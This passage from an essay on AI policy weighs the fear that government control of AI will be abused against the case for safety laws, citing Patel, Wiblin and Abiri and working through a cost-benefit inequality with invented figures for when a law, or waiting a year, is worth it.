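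Wiblin (2026) answers a cruder version of the argument. The investor Marc Andreessen had accused people of calling for government control of AI and then opposing it once it arrived. Wiblin replies that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets for safety and still object if the chief closes them to collect bribes. In his view, what matters is how the government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Patel's worry, because a corrupt fire chief would be using the same power that an honest one needs.

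Patel says his argument depends most on his expectation that many competing companies will have powerful AI, with rivals matching today's best models within about 12 months. He agrees that if only one organisation could build such systems, it should not be a private company.

His newer forecast makes that belief harder to hold. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks automated research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. If so, a rival 12 months behind might be far less capable. Computing power is also concentrated. Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told him in August that about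 a third of the computing capacity coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

A less competitive industry would strengthen the case for some public control but also make that control more dangerous in the wrong hands. On 27 November, Patel (2026) summarised a discussion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which his guests considered a global treaty on superintelligence. Such a treaty would be government coordination on the largest scale, but Patel did not retract his own views by summarising those of his guests.

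### Does fear of overreach serve AI companies?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that deregulation persists because powerful people benefit from it, since companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. The paper attacks the claim that a country must drop safety rules to win an AI race, which is a different argument from the fear of overreach. But the same people often make both arguments, as Sacks reportedly did when he phoned the president in May.

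Some companies have an interest in exaggerating the danger of creep. Others have an interest in playing it down, since licensing can protect established firms from new competitors. Lyons notes that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are true. One useful check is how a company responds to a narrow law. A duty to publish a safety framework gives officials little authority that they could later expand, so a company that opposes even that is probably more worried about cost or embarrassment than about state control.

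Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and uses this to argue that a country gains little lasting advantage by dropping its rules. The same figures also support Patel's prediction in March that many organisations will have powerful AI.

### When is a safety law worth the risk?

The choice can be written as a simple inequality. A law is worth passing if

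*H* > *C* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *K*

*H* is the expected harm the law prevents, and *C* is the cost of complying with it, including the value lost when products are delayed. *K* is the harm done if officials seriously misuse their power over AI. The chance of such misuse is *p*₀ without the law and *p*₁ with it.

Suppose a law would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, so *H* is $100 billion. All the figures in this example are invented.

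| | Optimist about officials | Pessimist about officials |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented (*H*) | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Compliance cost (*C*) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of serious misuse without the law (*p*₀) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of serious misuse with the law (*p*₁) | 22% | 30% |
| Cost of misuse (*K*) | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Expected cost of the added misuse | $40 billion | $200 billion |
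| Total expected cost | $60 billion | $220 billion |
| Decision | Pass the law | Reject it |

The optimist and the pessimist reach opposite decisions only because they disagree about how much this law would add to the risk of misuse. They agree about the danger of AI, the burden on companies and the harm a bad government could do. The decision changes at an added risk of four percentage points, because (100 − 20) ÷ 2,000 = 0.04. Doubling the compliance cost would not change either decision.

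The calculation should count only the risk that the law adds. If the optimist attributed the whole 22% to the law, its expected cost would rise to $460 billion, and a worthwhile law would look terrible. Hegseth's threats and the June letter came from powers that officials already had, so they are mainly evidence that *p*₀ is high. They bear on *p*₁ only as a sign of how officials might use one more power. Patel himself writes that the government has far more leverage over companies than people had realised, through power permits, antitrust cases and contracts. That existing leverage reduces how much a narrow law is likely to add.

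A statute could even reduce the risk of misuse. If it replaced private letters with public criteria and a judge, the chance of misuse might fall from 20% to 17%. That reduction would be worth $60 billion, three times the law's compliance cost, even if the law prevented no catastrophe. Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument is strongest in this form, but only if the statute actually replaces the older powers.

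Critics also dispute other terms in the calculation. Lyons thinks vetting would prevent little harm and cost start-ups a lot. Patel would probably say that $2 trillion values the loss of a free society far too low. If that loss were valued at $20 trillion, an added risk of just 0.4 percentage points would be enough to reject the law. But AI powerful enough to make tyranny ten times worse might also make accidents ten times worse. If *H* and *K* both rise tenfold, the optimist still passes the law ($1 trillion against $420 billion) and the pessimist still rejects it ($1 trillion against $2.02 trillion). Believing that AI will be very powerful therefore does not settle whether to pass the law.

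The timing of the danger matters more to people who want to wait. Suppose the law has the optimist's total expected cost of $60 billion and an even chance of preventing either $200 billion of harm over ten years or none, depending on whether the danger is real. Passing it now has an expected net benefit of $40 billion. Suppose also that waiting a year would show whether the danger is real. If the harm is spread evenly over the ten years, legislators who wait lose $20 billion of the benefit when the danger is real but avoid a useless law when it is not. They have an even chance of a net benefit of $120 billion or zero. Their expected net benefit is therefore $60 billion, so waiting is better than passing the law now.

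If half of the danger falls in the first year, waiting is worth only half of $40 billion, or $20 billion, and legislators should act now. So if Patel's new forecast is right, it weakens Ball's old case for waiting more than it weakens Patel's own case against giving the state more power.
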